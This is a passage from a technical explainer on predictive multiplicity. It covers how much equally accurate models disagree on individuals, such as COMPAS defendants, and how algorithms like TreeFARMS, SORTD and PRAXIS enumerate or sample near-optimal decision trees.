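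Singh and Castillo also prove a lower limit on agreement. For a given average error, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly, so that the same number of models misjudge each person. Average self-consistency is therefore at least 1 − 2μ(K − μ) / (K(K − 1)), where μ is K times the average error. (They give a slightly tighter version when μ is not a whole number.) Classifiers A to D meet this limit exactly. With four models and an average error of 25%, μ is 1 and the limit is 0.5. Every point has a self-consistency of 0.5, because three of the four classifiers agree on it and the other differs.

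The scoring systems that Singh and Castillo fitted before searching for smaller gaps between groups had a test error of roughly 35%. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, the lower limit on agreement is about 54%. The observed agreement was much higher, at 91%, because the models' mistakes largely overlapped, as they did on COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that the two extra requirements may also have raised agreement by ruling out some models that would have disagreed.

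The study confirms the 2020 findings only in part. In both studies, the prediction for a sizeable minority depended on the choice of model, and 30% is well within the earlier range of 4% to 53%. But the 78 models are only some of the near-optimal ones, and Singh and Castillo leave open whether another good model could reverse a particular person's prediction, so the true ambiguity could be much higher than 30%. It could also be lower, because their solver ran out of time before proving that it had found the best model, and some of the 78 may not be within the tolerance. They conclude that having many good models need not lead to severe disagreement. Their results support this well for a typical pair of models, but they did not measure the worst case.

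Singh and Castillo also tested settling disputed cases by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, so that a prisoner was flagged only if every model flagged them. Accuracy on the test data was 71.2%, compared with an average of 64.6% for the scoring systems fitted before the fairness search. The share of non-recidivists wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of recidivists missed rose from 17% to 31%. Accuracy improved partly because most people in the test data did not reoffend, so treating disputed cases as low risk was usually right.

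### Risk scores

Many tools report a probability instead of a yes or no, and two models can agree on every yes-or-no prediction while giving very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) illustrates this with 400 artificial data points and two classifiers that perform almost equally well. For one point, the first classifier gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40.0%. Both are below 50%, so ambiguity as defined above would not count this as a disagreement, but a doctor or a judge might well treat the two risks differently.

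Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore count a prediction as conflicting if it differs from the baseline's by at least δ, a threshold the user chooses. The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy stay the same, except that |f(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ replaces f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ). With δ = 20 percentage points, a change from 9.3% to 40.0% counts as a conflict, but a change to 25% does not. They also report each person's viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-optimal model assigns to that person.

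They applied the measures to logistic regression on seven real datasets. The table shows results for three, with δ set to 20 percentage points and a tolerance of 1%. The tolerance here applies to the logistic loss, which grows as a model's probabilities get further from the actual outcomes.

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
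| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |

For apnea, almost every patient's risk could change by at least 20 points under some near-optimal model, but no single such model would change the risk that much for more than 1.2% of patients. A hospital that switched to another near-optimal model would see few large changes, but a patient would still have good reason to doubt their own score.

In experiments on artificial data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as the two outcomes became harder to separate. Unusual cases were more likely to be ambiguous if they lay close to the boundary between the predicted outcomes. Cases in a minority group were more likely to be ambiguous than those in the majority when the minority group's features followed a different pattern. In the real data, ambiguity was high for people whose baseline risk was near 50% and low for people with common combinations of features. When more than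 20 other records had the same features, fewer than 10% of cases were ambiguous.

On the rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. Marx and colleagues, who studied yes-or-no predictions of violent rearrest, had found that conflicting predictions affected African Americans far more than Caucasians. The group most affected can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted and how disagreement is measured, so a finding from one tool may not hold for another.

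### Counting how many models disagree

Ambiguity treats a person the same way whether one model in a million dissents or half of them do. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio, which is the share of models on the losing side of the vote about a person:

conflict ratio = min(number predicting yes, number predicting no) / number of models.

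The conflict ratio ranges from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they split evenly. δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above δ. Here δ is a share of models instead of a change in risk. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary ambiguity.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results for the same set of models. Imagine a lender with 100 applicants, 1,000 near-optimal models and a baseline model that approves everyone. A different ten models refuse each applicant. Ambiguity is therefore 100%, which suggests that every decision is arbitrary. But 99% of the models approve any given applicant, so the conflict ratio is 0.01 for every applicant and self-consistency is 98%, which suggests that hardly any decisions are arbitrary.

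If the models instead split 500 to 500 on ten of the applicants and unanimously approve the other 90, ambiguity falls from 100% to 10%, but the average conflict ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.05. A model picked at random is now equally likely to approve or reject each of those ten people.

Cooper and colleagues found many real cases on which models split almost evenly. They trained 100 logistic regression models on random subsamples of the COMPAS data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 predicted that the first would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. With 101 random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5. Because these models came from resampling the data, they are not a Rashomon set. The results describe how unstable a training procedure is,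 so they can't be compared directly with the 91% from Catalonia.

Even when models agree on a prediction, they may all be wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) give this warning in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, where they use a consistency score to decide which predictions a human should review. The two COMPAS models that were both wrong about a quarter of the people are an example. On the 100 points, each of the four classifiers gets 25 wrong, but their majority vote happens to get every point right.

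Frohnapfel and colleagues applied their measures to a complete set of more than two million near-optimal decision trees for COMPAS. For about 52% of people, the trees did not all make the same prediction. This is close to the 44% that Marx and colleagues found, although they studied linear classifiers and used a smaller tolerance. The tolerance for the trees was 0.05 on an objective that included a penalty for leaves.

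Adding models to a set can only raise ordinary ambiguity or leave it unchanged, because any model that already disagreed is still in the set. A conflict ratio can rise or fall, so it depends on exactly which models one counts. For example, of the nine trees for the 100 points, four predict positive and five predict negative for the group with only feature 2. Xin and colleagues' rule removes the two one-question trees, which leaves four positive and three negative. The majority prediction changes even though the set still contains every prediction pattern it had before.

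## What does a sample of good models miss?

The complete set of two million trees that Frohnapfel and colleagues used is unusual. For most kinds of model, nobody can list the whole Rashomon set, so researchers train tens or hundreds of models, keep those within the tolerance and count the conflicts among them. Singh and Castillo describe a trade-off between enumeration, which finds every member but is feasible only for some classes, such as sparse decision trees, and sampling, which handles larger problems but is incomplete. How much the incompleteness matters depends on what one wants to measure and where the sample comes from.

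### A lower bound

Ambiguity computed from a sample of the set, with the same baseline, is at most the true value, because adding models can never lower it. The same holds for discrepancy, because the largest value among some of the models can't exceed the largest among all of them.

Take classifier A as the baseline on the 100 points, and suppose we have found only one rival, B. B reverses A's predictions for the two groups that have feature 1, so measured ambiguity is 50%. Adding C reverses the predictions for one more group, which raises ambiguity to 75%, and adding D covers the last group, which raises it to 100%. Measured discrepancy stays at 50% because each rival reverses exactly 50 predictions. One well-chosen model is enough to measure discrepancy correctly, but measuring ambiguity may require a different model for each person.

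A sample of good models can prove that a conflict exists, but it can't rule one out. If one model in the sample contradicts the baseline about a defendant, that defendant's prediction depends on the choice of model, however small the sample. If all the models in the sample agree, good models that nobody trained may still disagree. Marx and colleagues say that a pool of models fitted in the ordinary way can detect predictive multiplicity, but that nobody should use one to certify its absence.

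The bound holds only if the sampled models belong to the set, which was uncertain for the 78 models from Catalonia. An analyst who doesn't know the lowest possible error will usually measure the tolerance from the best model found so far. Suppose the lowest possible error is 32.7% but the best model in the pool has an error of 34%. A tolerance of one percentage point then admits models with errors up to 35%, instead of 33.7%. Some conflicts in such a pool may come from models that aren't near-optimal, so the measured ambiguity could even be too high.

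A sample can overestimate or underestimate averages such as self-consistency or a conflict ratio, but a fair sample gets close with relatively few models. Suppose 30% of the models in a Rashomon set would refuse a certain applicant, and we draw 1,000 models at random, with every member equally likely on each draw. About 95% of the time, between 27% and 33% of the drawn models will refuse the applicant, whether the set has a hundred thousand members or a trillion. The reason to find every model is to answer other kinds of questions, such as whether any good model would approve a particular applicant.

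### The chance of missing a conflict

If a share q of the set reverses a person's prediction, a single uniform draw misses those models with probability 1 − q, and m independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − q)^m.

If one in a million near-optimal models reverses a prediction and we draw 10,000 models at random, the chance of missing every model that reverses it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. If a fraction q of the models reverse the prediction, we need about 3/q draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, or three million draws in this case.

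If 10,000 uniform draws all agree, the same formula gives 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 models in the whole set disagree with them. In a set of 10⁸ trees, such as the one for Monk2, that bound still allows about 30,000 trees that disagree.

A sample of good models can miss reversed predictions at many points in a dataset, and so understate ambiguity. In the earlier example, where the class can produce every labelling of 100 points and the tolerance is one mistake, true ambiguity is 100%, but only one of the 101 patterns reverses any given point.

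| Uniform draws | Expected ambiguity in the sample |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Seeing all 100 conflicts takes about 520 draws on average, roughly five times the number of models in the set, because the later draws mostly repeat conflicts we have already seen. Listing every model in the set directly would be quicker.

If only one good model in a million gives a person a different prediction, that person has a weak complaint that the decision was arbitrary. But a lender searching for a less discriminatory model may need only one, however rare it is. The share of good models that make a given prediction can also mislead when the models are trees, because a uniform draw favours the prediction patterns with the most near-duplicate trees, even over equally accurate patterns.

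### A pool of fitted models and the exact answer

These calculations assume uniform draws, which ordinary training methods don't provide. Marx and colleagues measured the effect on the COMPAS data for any rearrest. They fitted 1,100 linear classifiers by penalised logistic regression, which estimates probabilities while discouraging large weights, and used a different combination of two penalties for each. Their baseline was the model that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on parts of the data held back from training. The table compares the results from these models with the exact values for all linear classifiers, at a tolerance of one percentage point.

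| | Pool of 1,100 models | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10% | 44% |
| Discrepancy | 7% | 17% |

The pool's ambiguity was less than a quarter of the true figure, so an analyst with only the pool would have concluded that the choice of model affects one person in ten, when it affects more than four in ten.

Marx and colleagues attribute the gap to how little of the class the pool covers. A linear classifier with 18 features has 19 adjustable numbers, including the constant, but the pool contains only the combinations reached by varying two penalties. Fitting another thousand models this way would mostly add models that fall between the existing ones. Part of the gap may also come from the baselines, since the exact figures use the classifier with the lowest training error as their baseline instead of the cross-validated one.

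Logistic regression also minimises a smooth substitute for training error, which is much easier to minimise than the error itself. A model that does well on one may do badly on the other, and the 100 points are an extreme case. Among the 50 points that have feature 1, half are positive and half negative, and the same is true of the 50 that lack it. Feature 2 is just as uninformative on its own. The logistic loss is therefore lowest when both weights and the constant are zero, which gives every point a probability of 50%. Adding a penalty doesn't change this solution, because penalties only pull the weights towards zero.

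All 1,100 fits would then be the same classifier. Its total is never above zero, so it labels every point negative and gets half of them wrong, twice as many as A, B, C or D. At any tolerance below 25 percentage points, the pool would contain no member of the Rashomon set, and the pool's measured ambiguity would be zero instead of the true 100%.

Real data are rarely this awkward, but Marx and colleagues warn that a set defined by a substitute loss can overstate or understate the conflict between models. Models that are near-optimal on the substitute can differ a lot from models that are near-optimal on training error.

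Marx and colleagues found the exact values without listing the models. They searched the whole class directly, allowing up to six hours for each of the two measures. Even if such a search runs out of time, it gives both lower and upper limits on ambiguity, while a sample gives no upper limit.

### Sampled trees and the full list

For decision trees, Xin and colleagues had the complete list, so they could check directly how much of it other methods find. They compared their enumeration algorithm with four alternatives on ten datasets and gave every method about the same amount of time:

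- BART, a Bayesian method that draws trees from a posterior distribution
- random forests, which grow many trees on random samples of the data
- CART, a classic tree-growing algorithm, which they ran on random samples
- GOSDT, which finds the best sparse tree for a dataset and which they also ran on random samples

On Monk2, enumeration found about 10⁸ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, BART found 488 distinct trees and the other methods found around 20,000. Almost none of these trees were in the Rashomon set. The next table shows roughly how many distinct members of the set each method found on five datasets, calculated from the running times and rates that Xin and colleagues report. FICO is a credit-risk dataset, Bar comes from a survey about whether people would accept a bar coupon, and the last dataset records votes in the US Congress.

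| Dataset | Trees in the set | BART | Random forest | CART | GOSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 | 106 million | 1 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Bar | 5.1 million | 38 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 265,000 | under 1 | 210 | 140 | 6 |
| FICO | 81,000 | under 20 | 12,400 | 190 | under 20 |
| Congressional votes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Rashomon set for COMPAS has far fewer trees here than the 10¹² mentioned earlier because the leaf penalty is twice as large and the tolerance is 10% instead of 15%.

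A method's recall is the share of the true set that it finds. On Monk2, the best of the four alternatives had a recall of about one in eight million. Xin and colleagues conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set. That is true of the large sets in the table, but the random forest found about 15% of the trees on FICO, and three of the four methods found the only near-optimal tree for the congressional votes. FICO took by far the longest to enumerate, a little over an hour, so the random forest had more time there than on any other dataset.

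Xin and colleagues add that they had to enumerate the set to learn how little of it the other methods find. Someone with 20,000 trees from Monk2 and the best tree's score could have checked which of them were near-optimal, but would not have known from those trees that another hundred million existed.

The experiment counted trees, but many trees make the same predictions, so a method can miss nearly all the trees without missing nearly all the conflicts between their predictions. Xin and colleagues did not measure how much ambiguity the four methods would have missed. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that small, varied collections of models can come close to the full set on some measures of conflict.

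### Why the other methods find so few

Sampling misses many good trees partly because GOSDT returns only one tree per run. To collect 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds, it would have to finish more than two million runs a second and never return the same tree twice. But Xin and colleagues report that many random samples of the data led to the same best tree, while others led to trees that were not near-optimal on the full dataset.

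The other methods also produced many duplicates, which uniform draws from such a large set would rarely do. Drawing 10,000 trees uniformly from 10⁸ would produce about 0.5 matching pairs on average. Frequent duplicates therefore indicate that a method keeps drawing the same few trees, but an analyst could easily misread them as a sign that few good trees remain to find.

CART and random forests build trees greedily. They choose the question that best separates the labels right away, then do the same within each branch, and never revise an earlier choice. On the 100 points, neither feature improves the predictions by itself. A greedy method that requires each question to improve them would stop at a single leaf, with an error of 50%, and would never reach the two trees that label every point correctly. The same can happen on real data when a question is useful only in combination with a later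 one.

Greedy methods also don't minimise the objective that defines the set. They try to make the labels within each leaf as uniform as possible, without the penalty of λ per leaf. On Monk2, where each leaf adds as much to the objective as 1.7 mistakes, a new leaf that corrects only one mistake makes the objective worse. A greedy method may make many such splits and end up with an accurate tree that is too large for the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues did limit the CART and random forest trees to 50 leaves, with at least 1% of the data in each leaf, but 1% of Monk2 is only two points. Stricter limits might have given these methods a better score.

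BART has a related problem. It draws trees in proportion to their posterior probability, which isn't the same as the objective. If there are enough mediocre trees, most draws can land among them, as with the 800 improbable models in the first section. Xin and colleagues used settings that favour simpler trees and kept only every tenth draw to make successive trees less alike, but BART still found almost no members of the Rashomon set on most of the datasets in the table.

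Arslan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 for regression trees, which predict a number instead of a label. They ran CART and STreeD, an algorithm that finds the best tree, repeatedly on random halves of the data for 60 seconds. On one of three datasets, about synchronous electric machines, their own enumeration algorithm listed the whole Rashomon set within two seconds, while CART and STreeD found only a fraction of it in the time allowed. On the other two, about aerofoil noise and bicycle rental in Seoul, enumeration found orders of magnitude more near-optimal trees than either. Greedy construction can't be the whole explanation, because STreeD isn't greedy and finds the best tree for each sample. Solving one random sample after another is itself a slow way to collect near-optimal trees.

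In 2026, Heile and colleagues tested LicketySPLIT, a method between the two. It scores each possible question by completing the rest of the tree greedily, keeps the best question, and repeats the process further down. They ran it on bootstrap samples (random resamples) of four datasets that were too large for exact enumeration within 40 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. It found either no near-optimal trees or a small fraction of those that their own approximate search found in the same time. That search may also miss some near-optimal trees, so bootstrapping may find an even smaller share of the full set.

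More models don't solve the problem if they all come from similar training runs. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the test points lay in a region where the two labels were completely mixed, so good models should split evenly on those points. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying the depth, the splitting rule and the random seed. The trees behaved alike even in the mixed region, and the measured conflict was far too low. Changing the training data between runs brought the measurements much closer to the truth.

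Their benchmark, however, was how much models would disagree if someone collected the data again. Resampling can estimate that disagreement well even if it is a poor way to find the members of a particular Rashomon set.

### Drawing from a stored set

Sampling works much better when the full set is already available. The 10¹² trees for COMPAS are too many to hold in memory individually, but many share the same subtrees, so Xin and colleagues can store them compactly. If any of three left-hand subtrees can go with any of four right-hand ones, seven stored parts represent 12 trees. The program also stores how many trees each part represents. To give every tree the same chance of being chosen, it picks a random number between 1 and the size of the set, then uses the counts to find the tree with that number without writing out the others.

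Xin and colleagues tested how well random samples recover the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all near-optimal trees. This range is hard to estimate because a sample can miss both extremes. They measured each tree's reliance on a feature by swapping that feature's values between data points and seeing how much the tree's objective worsened. On four datasets, they compared the range from the complete set with the ranges from random samples of 1%, 5% and 25% of the trees, using five random seeds for each sample size. A 25% sample was usually sufficient, and even the smaller ones generally came close.

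These samples are large compared with those in the previous comparisons. A quarter of the Monk2 set would be more than 25 million trees. If ten trees in a set have nearly the highest reliance on a feature, a 25% sample misses all ten about 6% of the time, while a 1% sample misses them about 90% of the time. The 1% samples still did well, which suggests that many more than ten trees usually come close to the highest and lowest reliance. This is plausible when a set contains so many near-duplicates.

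The miss formula still applies to rare conflicts. If only one tree in the set reverses someone's prediction, a 25% sample has a 75% chance of missing it. Sampling saves memory and the time needed to examine every tree, but the program still has to run the search, because it can't compute the counts until it has enumerated the set.

### Uniform draws without the whole list

Rule sets are another kind of model, which predict positive if at least one of their "if … then" rules applies. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) samples the near-optimal rule sets almost uniformly without enumerating them all. Its method divides all possible rule sets into random cells, enumerates the near-optimal ones in a single cell and draws one of those.

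To make the cells, the program picks about half of the candidate rules at random and separates the rule sets that contain an even number of the picked rules from those that contain an odd number. This splits the Rashomon set roughly in half. Twenty such splits, each with a new random pick, give about a million cells, so a Rashomon set of 10⁸ members would have around 95 in each. The program adjusts the number of splits until the cells are small enough to enumerate but large enough to keep the draws fair. Every member then has the same chance of being selected, to within a factor the user chooses in advance.

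The same method also estimates the size of the set. The program counts the near-optimal rule sets in one cell and multiplies the count by the number of cells. It repeats this for many random divisions and takes the median. For 95% confidence, the formula that Ciaperoni and colleagues use gives 101 repetitions.

So a uniform sample doesn't always require the whole list, but the guarantee still depends on searching one cell completely. Missing some of that cell's members would make the draws non-uniform and the estimated size too low. Ciaperoni and colleagues also offer a faster method that builds rule sets in stages and keeps only a random selection of the unfinished ones at each stage. It guarantees uniformity only as the number kept grows towards infinity. They leave the extension to decision trees for future work.

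## How can every near-optimal decision tree be found?

Scoring every possible tree works only for very small problems. A computer that scored a billion trees a second would need about 266 years to get through the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees counted earlier for 20 features and a depth of four. At a depth of five it would need about 8 × 10²¹ years.

Complete enumeration is still possible, partly because the trees share many parts. The good ways to continue below a question depend only on which data points reach that part of the tree. After j questions, this depends on which j features the path has used and what the answers were, but not on the order of the questions. There are C(20, j) × 2ʲ such combinations, so paths of up to four questions lead to at most 87,441 different subsets of the data. With dynamic programming, an algorithm can work out the good subtrees for each subset once and reuse them in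 every tree where that subset occurs.

The algorithm also needs a way to reject many bad trees at once. Because the list must be complete, it may reject a group of trees only if it can prove that none of them is near-optimal.

### Rejecting unfinished trees

TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees. It considers unfinished trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split. The errors in the final leaves are already known. The open leaves might, at best, turn into subtrees that make no mistakes at all. Every further split adds a leaf and its penalty, so the number of leaves can only rise. However we finish the tree, its objective will therefore be at least

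bound = share of all points misclassified in the final leaves + λ × current number of leaves.

If this bound is above the threshold for the Rashomon set, the algorithm can discard the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

Suppose a new dataset has 100 rows, the leaf penalty λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.22. An unfinished tree has three leaves, and the two that are final contain 20 errors. Its bound is 0.20 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.23, which is above the threshold, so none of its extensions can qualify. If the open leaf is directly below the first question, and the search covers trees of depth four with 20 features, calculating this one bound rules out about 646 million ways to complete the tree.

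With 17 errors in the final leaves, the bound is only 0.20 and the algorithm keeps the tree. But this bound assumes the open leaf can become perfect, which may be too generous. Suppose ten rows in that leaf have identical features, seven of them positive and three negative. Every tree has to give all ten the same prediction, so it will get at least three wrong. Adding these unavoidable errors raises the bound to 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.23, and the algorithm can discard the tree.

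A third check computes the bound after one more split. If the final leaves contain 19 errors and there are no unavoidable errors elsewhere, the current bound is exactly 0.22. The tree may still qualify as it stands, but any further split would add a leaf and raise the bound to 0.23. The algorithm therefore keeps the tree as a candidate but does not extend it.

Making a leaf final loses no trees, because the search also considers a copy of the unfinished tree in which that leaf can still be split, and evaluates it using that copy's own bound.

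### TreeFARMS step by step

TreeFARMS builds on GOSDT, the program for finding a single best sparse tree, and works in four steps.

1. It runs GOSDT to find the lowest possible objective, say 0.20.
2. It calculates the threshold. With a tolerance of 10%, this is 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.22.
3. It runs a modified version of GOSDT's search, which rejects only what the bounds prove to be above 0.22. The result is a graph of the surviving subsets of data and the questions that connect them.
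4. It extracts every tree in the graph with an objective of at most 0.22.

The modifications in the third step are essential. GOSDT searches for one best tree and lowers its cut-off each time it finds a better one, whereas TreeFARMS keeps the cut-off at the threshold throughout. Xin and colleagues also had to switch off two of GOSDT's rules that are valid for the best tree but not for near-optimal ones. With 1,000 rows and a λ of 0.01, for example, a split has to correct at least ten errors to make up for its extra leaf. A split that corrects only four can't be part of the best tree, because removing it would improve the objective by 0.006, but it can be part of a near-optimal tree.

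The extraction starts with the whole dataset and a maximum objective value of 0.22. For each surviving question, it sets a limit for each branch by subtracting the other branch's minimum from the total limit. If the right subtree must contribute at least 0.08, the left subtree can contribute at most 0.14. The program lists all left subtrees within that limit, does the same on the right, and keeps the combinations that add up to 0.22 or less. It finds the subtrees in the same way, one level further down.

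The set is complete because the program rejects only trees that provably exceed the threshold and extracts all the rest. The whole process took about 3 seconds on COMPAS, where the set had about 265,000 trees, and about four and a half minutes on the bar-coupon data, where it had 5.1 million.

### Storing millions of trees as one pair

TreeFARMS saves memory by storing shared subtrees once. It saves more by grouping subtrees that apply to the same subset of the data and have exactly the same objective value.

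The objective has few possible values compared with the number of trees. With 1,000 rows and a λ of 0.01, every objective is a multiple of 0.001. If the best objective is 0.300 and the threshold is 0.315, the near-optimal trees can have at most 16 different objectives, even if there are billions of them.

Suppose 1,000 subtrees on the left of a question all have an objective of 0.12, and 2,000 on the right all have an objective of 0.09. Any left subtree can go with any right one, and the total is always 0.21. The program needs only one addition to establish that all two million combinations qualify, and it stores them as one pair of groups.

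Xin and colleagues illustrate this with ten rows and a threshold of 0.40. The first question splits the rows five and five, and the next table shows the groups on each side.

| Side | Objective of the group | Subtrees in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 1 |
| Left | 0.20 | 2 |
| Left | 0.10 | 2 |
| Right | 0.20 | 1 |
| Right | 0.10 | 2 |

Five subtrees on the left and three on the right give 15 combinations, but the program has to check only the six pairs of groups. One pair, 0.30 + 0.20, exceeds the threshold. The other five pairs represent 14 trees with objectives of 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40. The reduction in checks is small here, but it multiplies at every level of a deeper tree.

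### Listing trees from best to worst

TreeFARMS users must choose the tolerance before the search starts. The set may contain billions of trees if the tolerance is too large, or only a handful if it is too small. If the search runs out of time, the trees found so far may not include the best ones.

Arslan and colleagues designed SORTD to avoid this by producing trees in order of their objective. A user can stop after, say, the best 10,000 trees without setting a tolerance. Whenever the search stops, the trees it has produced form a Rashomon set for some smaller tolerance.

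SORTD first finds the best tree and records the best objective for each subset of data it encounters. It then produces the other trees by merging sorted lists. In an example from Arslan and colleagues, the two best subtrees on the left of a question have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right have 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next tree comes from moving one place down either list, which gives 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. SORTD produces the tree with 0.42 and keeps the one with 0.50 in a queue.

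From 0.42, the algorithm again moves one place down each list. This adds 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72 to the queue, along with the sum of 0.10 and the third subtree on the right, if there is one. The algorithm always removes the smallest total in the queue next. Because moving down a list never lowers the total, combinations leave the queue in order, from the smallest total to the largest.

Each possible first question has its own sorted list of trees, and SORTD repeatedly takes the best remaining tree across all the lists. The lists of subtrees work the same way, and SORTD extends them only when it needs another entry.

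Much of SORTD's speed comes from a shortcut for the last two levels of the tree. If 60 positive points have feature 1 and 25 of those also have feature 2, subtraction shows that 35 have feature 1 but not feature 2. With such counts for every pair of features, SORTD can calculate the errors of all depth-two trees without splitting the data again. For 472 features and a depth of five, paths of up to five questions could lead to about 6 × 10¹² subsets, but the shortcut means SORTD needs only those defined by up to three questions, at most 1.4 × 10⁸.

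Arslan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 30 classification datasets, with depths of three to five and three different leaf penalties. For each combination, they found the tolerances that gave sets of at least 10, 100 and so on up to a million trees. Each program then had 300 seconds per tolerance to list the whole set. SORTD was up to two orders of magnitude faster. It produced most sets in under 10 seconds even at a depth of five, while TreeFARMS began to run out of time at depths above three. SORTD also used as little as a tenth of the memory, and usually less than a gigabyte.

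TreeFARMS is sometimes faster than SORTD. Heile and colleagues later timed both on larger problems and gave details for 24 datasets. SORTD finished 22 of them and TreeFARMS only four, but TreeFARMS was faster on three of those four. On a dataset of 1.2 million taxi trips with 27 features, TreeFARMS took 13 seconds and SORTD took six minutes.

One possible reason is how each program recognises a subset of data it has already processed. TreeFARMS records exactly which rows are in the subset, which takes a lot of memory but identifies every repeat. SORTD records only the answers that lead to the subset, so it repeats work when two different sets of answers select the same rows.

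SORTD can also use objectives other than classification error, as long as a tree's objective value can be computed from the values for its two branches. Squared error has this property, which let Arslan and colleagues list the near-optimal regression trees mentioned in the previous section.

### Greedy shortcuts

TreeFARMS and SORTD spend much of their time searching branches that contain no near-optimal trees but that the bounds can't rule out. A faster method has to reject some branches without proving that they contain no near-optimal trees.

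Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observed in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that the questions near the leaves of near-optimal trees are often the ones a greedy method would pick, while those near the top often are not. Their algorithm RESPLIT therefore searches the upper levels thoroughly and assumes greedy choices below them. It keeps each upper part whose greedy completion is good enough, then runs TreeFARMS at the ends of that part's branches to find other ways to complete the tree.

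Babbar and colleagues timed how long it took to compute ten Rashomon sets of depth-five trees from resampled versions of each dataset. RESPLIT took 18 seconds instead of 152 on COMPAS, and a little over three minutes instead of four hours on Bike, a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC.

However, some of the trees RESPLIT returns don't belong to the Rashomon set. All 27 belonged on COMPAS and 370 of 380 on Bike, but only 243 of 460 belonged on a dataset about HIV. One likely cause is that RESPLIT measures the tolerance from the best tree its partly greedy search can find, which may be worse than the true best. On each of the six datasets tested, at least 93% of the returned trees were within 0.01 of qualifying, but the tolerance was itself 0.01, so these trees could be up to twice as far from the best as the definition allowed.

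These figures measure the share of returned trees that qualify, but not how many qualifying trees RESPLIT missed. When Heile and colleagues ran RESPLIT on two datasets with hundreds of features, none of its trees came within the tolerance of the best tree the researchers knew of.

### PRAXIS

PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues published in 2026, uses quick estimates to reject branches. To estimate the objective for a subset of the data, it builds one reasonably good tree and takes that tree's objective. It builds the tree with a modified version of LicketySPLIT, the algorithm that tries out each question by completing the tree greedily. PRAXIS rejects a question if the estimates for its two branches add up to more than the threshold.

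TreeFARMS uses a bound that is never higher than the best achievable objective, so it never loses a near-optimal tree by rejecting a branch. PRAXIS instead uses an estimate that comes from an actual tree, so the estimate can be higher than the best achievable objective but never lower.

In the example with 100 rows and a threshold of 0.22, multiplying everything by 100 means that each error and each leaf adds 1 to a tree's score, and the threshold becomes 22. If the quick trees for the two branches score 12 and 11, their total is 23, so PRAXIS rejects the question. But the best subtree for the first branch might score only 11. Combining it with the quick tree for the second branch would give a tree that scores 22 and belongs to the Rashomon set, and PRAXIS would miss it.

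In return, PRAXIS never explores a dead end. When it accepts a question, the two quick trees already form a qualifying tree. Heile and colleagues prove that its running time is at most proportional to

|R| × n × k³ × d³,

where |R| is the number of trees in the set, n the number of rows, k the number of features and d the depth. In the worst case, TreeFARMS, SORTD and RESPLIT may need exponential time for each tree they return.

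PRAXIS revises the budgets of the branches to recover some of the trees it would otherwise miss. Suppose the total budget is 22, and the quick trees have objective values of 9 on the left and 12 on the right. The left branch gets a budget of 22 − 12 = 10. If the search there finds a subtree with a value of 8, the budget on the right becomes 22 − 8 = 14. If the search on the right then finds a subtree with a value of 11, the budget on the left rises to 22 − 11 = 11, and PRAXIS searches that side again. It continues until neither budget rises.

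### Which trees PRAXIS is sure to find

Heile and colleagues prove that PRAXIS will find a given near-optimal tree if a certain total is within the budget for every question in the tree. The total for a question is the sum of the quick estimates for the two branches below it and for every branch that leaves the path from the top of the tree to that question.

For example, suppose a tree first splits on age and then, for young people only, on income. For the age split, the estimates for young and old people must fit within the budget. For the income split, the estimates for old people, young people with high incomes and young people with low incomes must fit. The search may still find a tree that fails the condition, because the revised budgets can admit it later.

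A larger initial budget also helps. If the estimate for the full dataset is exact and no estimate within a given tree is more than 5% too high, a budget 5% larger guarantees that PRAXIS finds that tree. But the user usually won't know how far off the estimates are without solving the smaller problems exactly. With exact estimates, PRAXIS would find every near-optimal tree, but it would lose most of its speed.

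If the user sets the threshold directly, every tree that PRAXIS returns is within it, so there are no surplus trees as there are with RESPLIT. If the user gives a percentage tolerance instead, PRAXIS calculates the threshold from its own first quick tree, which may not be optimal, so the list can include surplus trees. PRAXIS can then remove them by recalculating the threshold from the best tree in the list. With a tolerance of 3%, that tree was optimal on every dataset where an exact solver could check it.

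### How PRAXIS performed

The table shows some of the running times that Heile and colleagues report for trees of depth five, with a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the program did not finish within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

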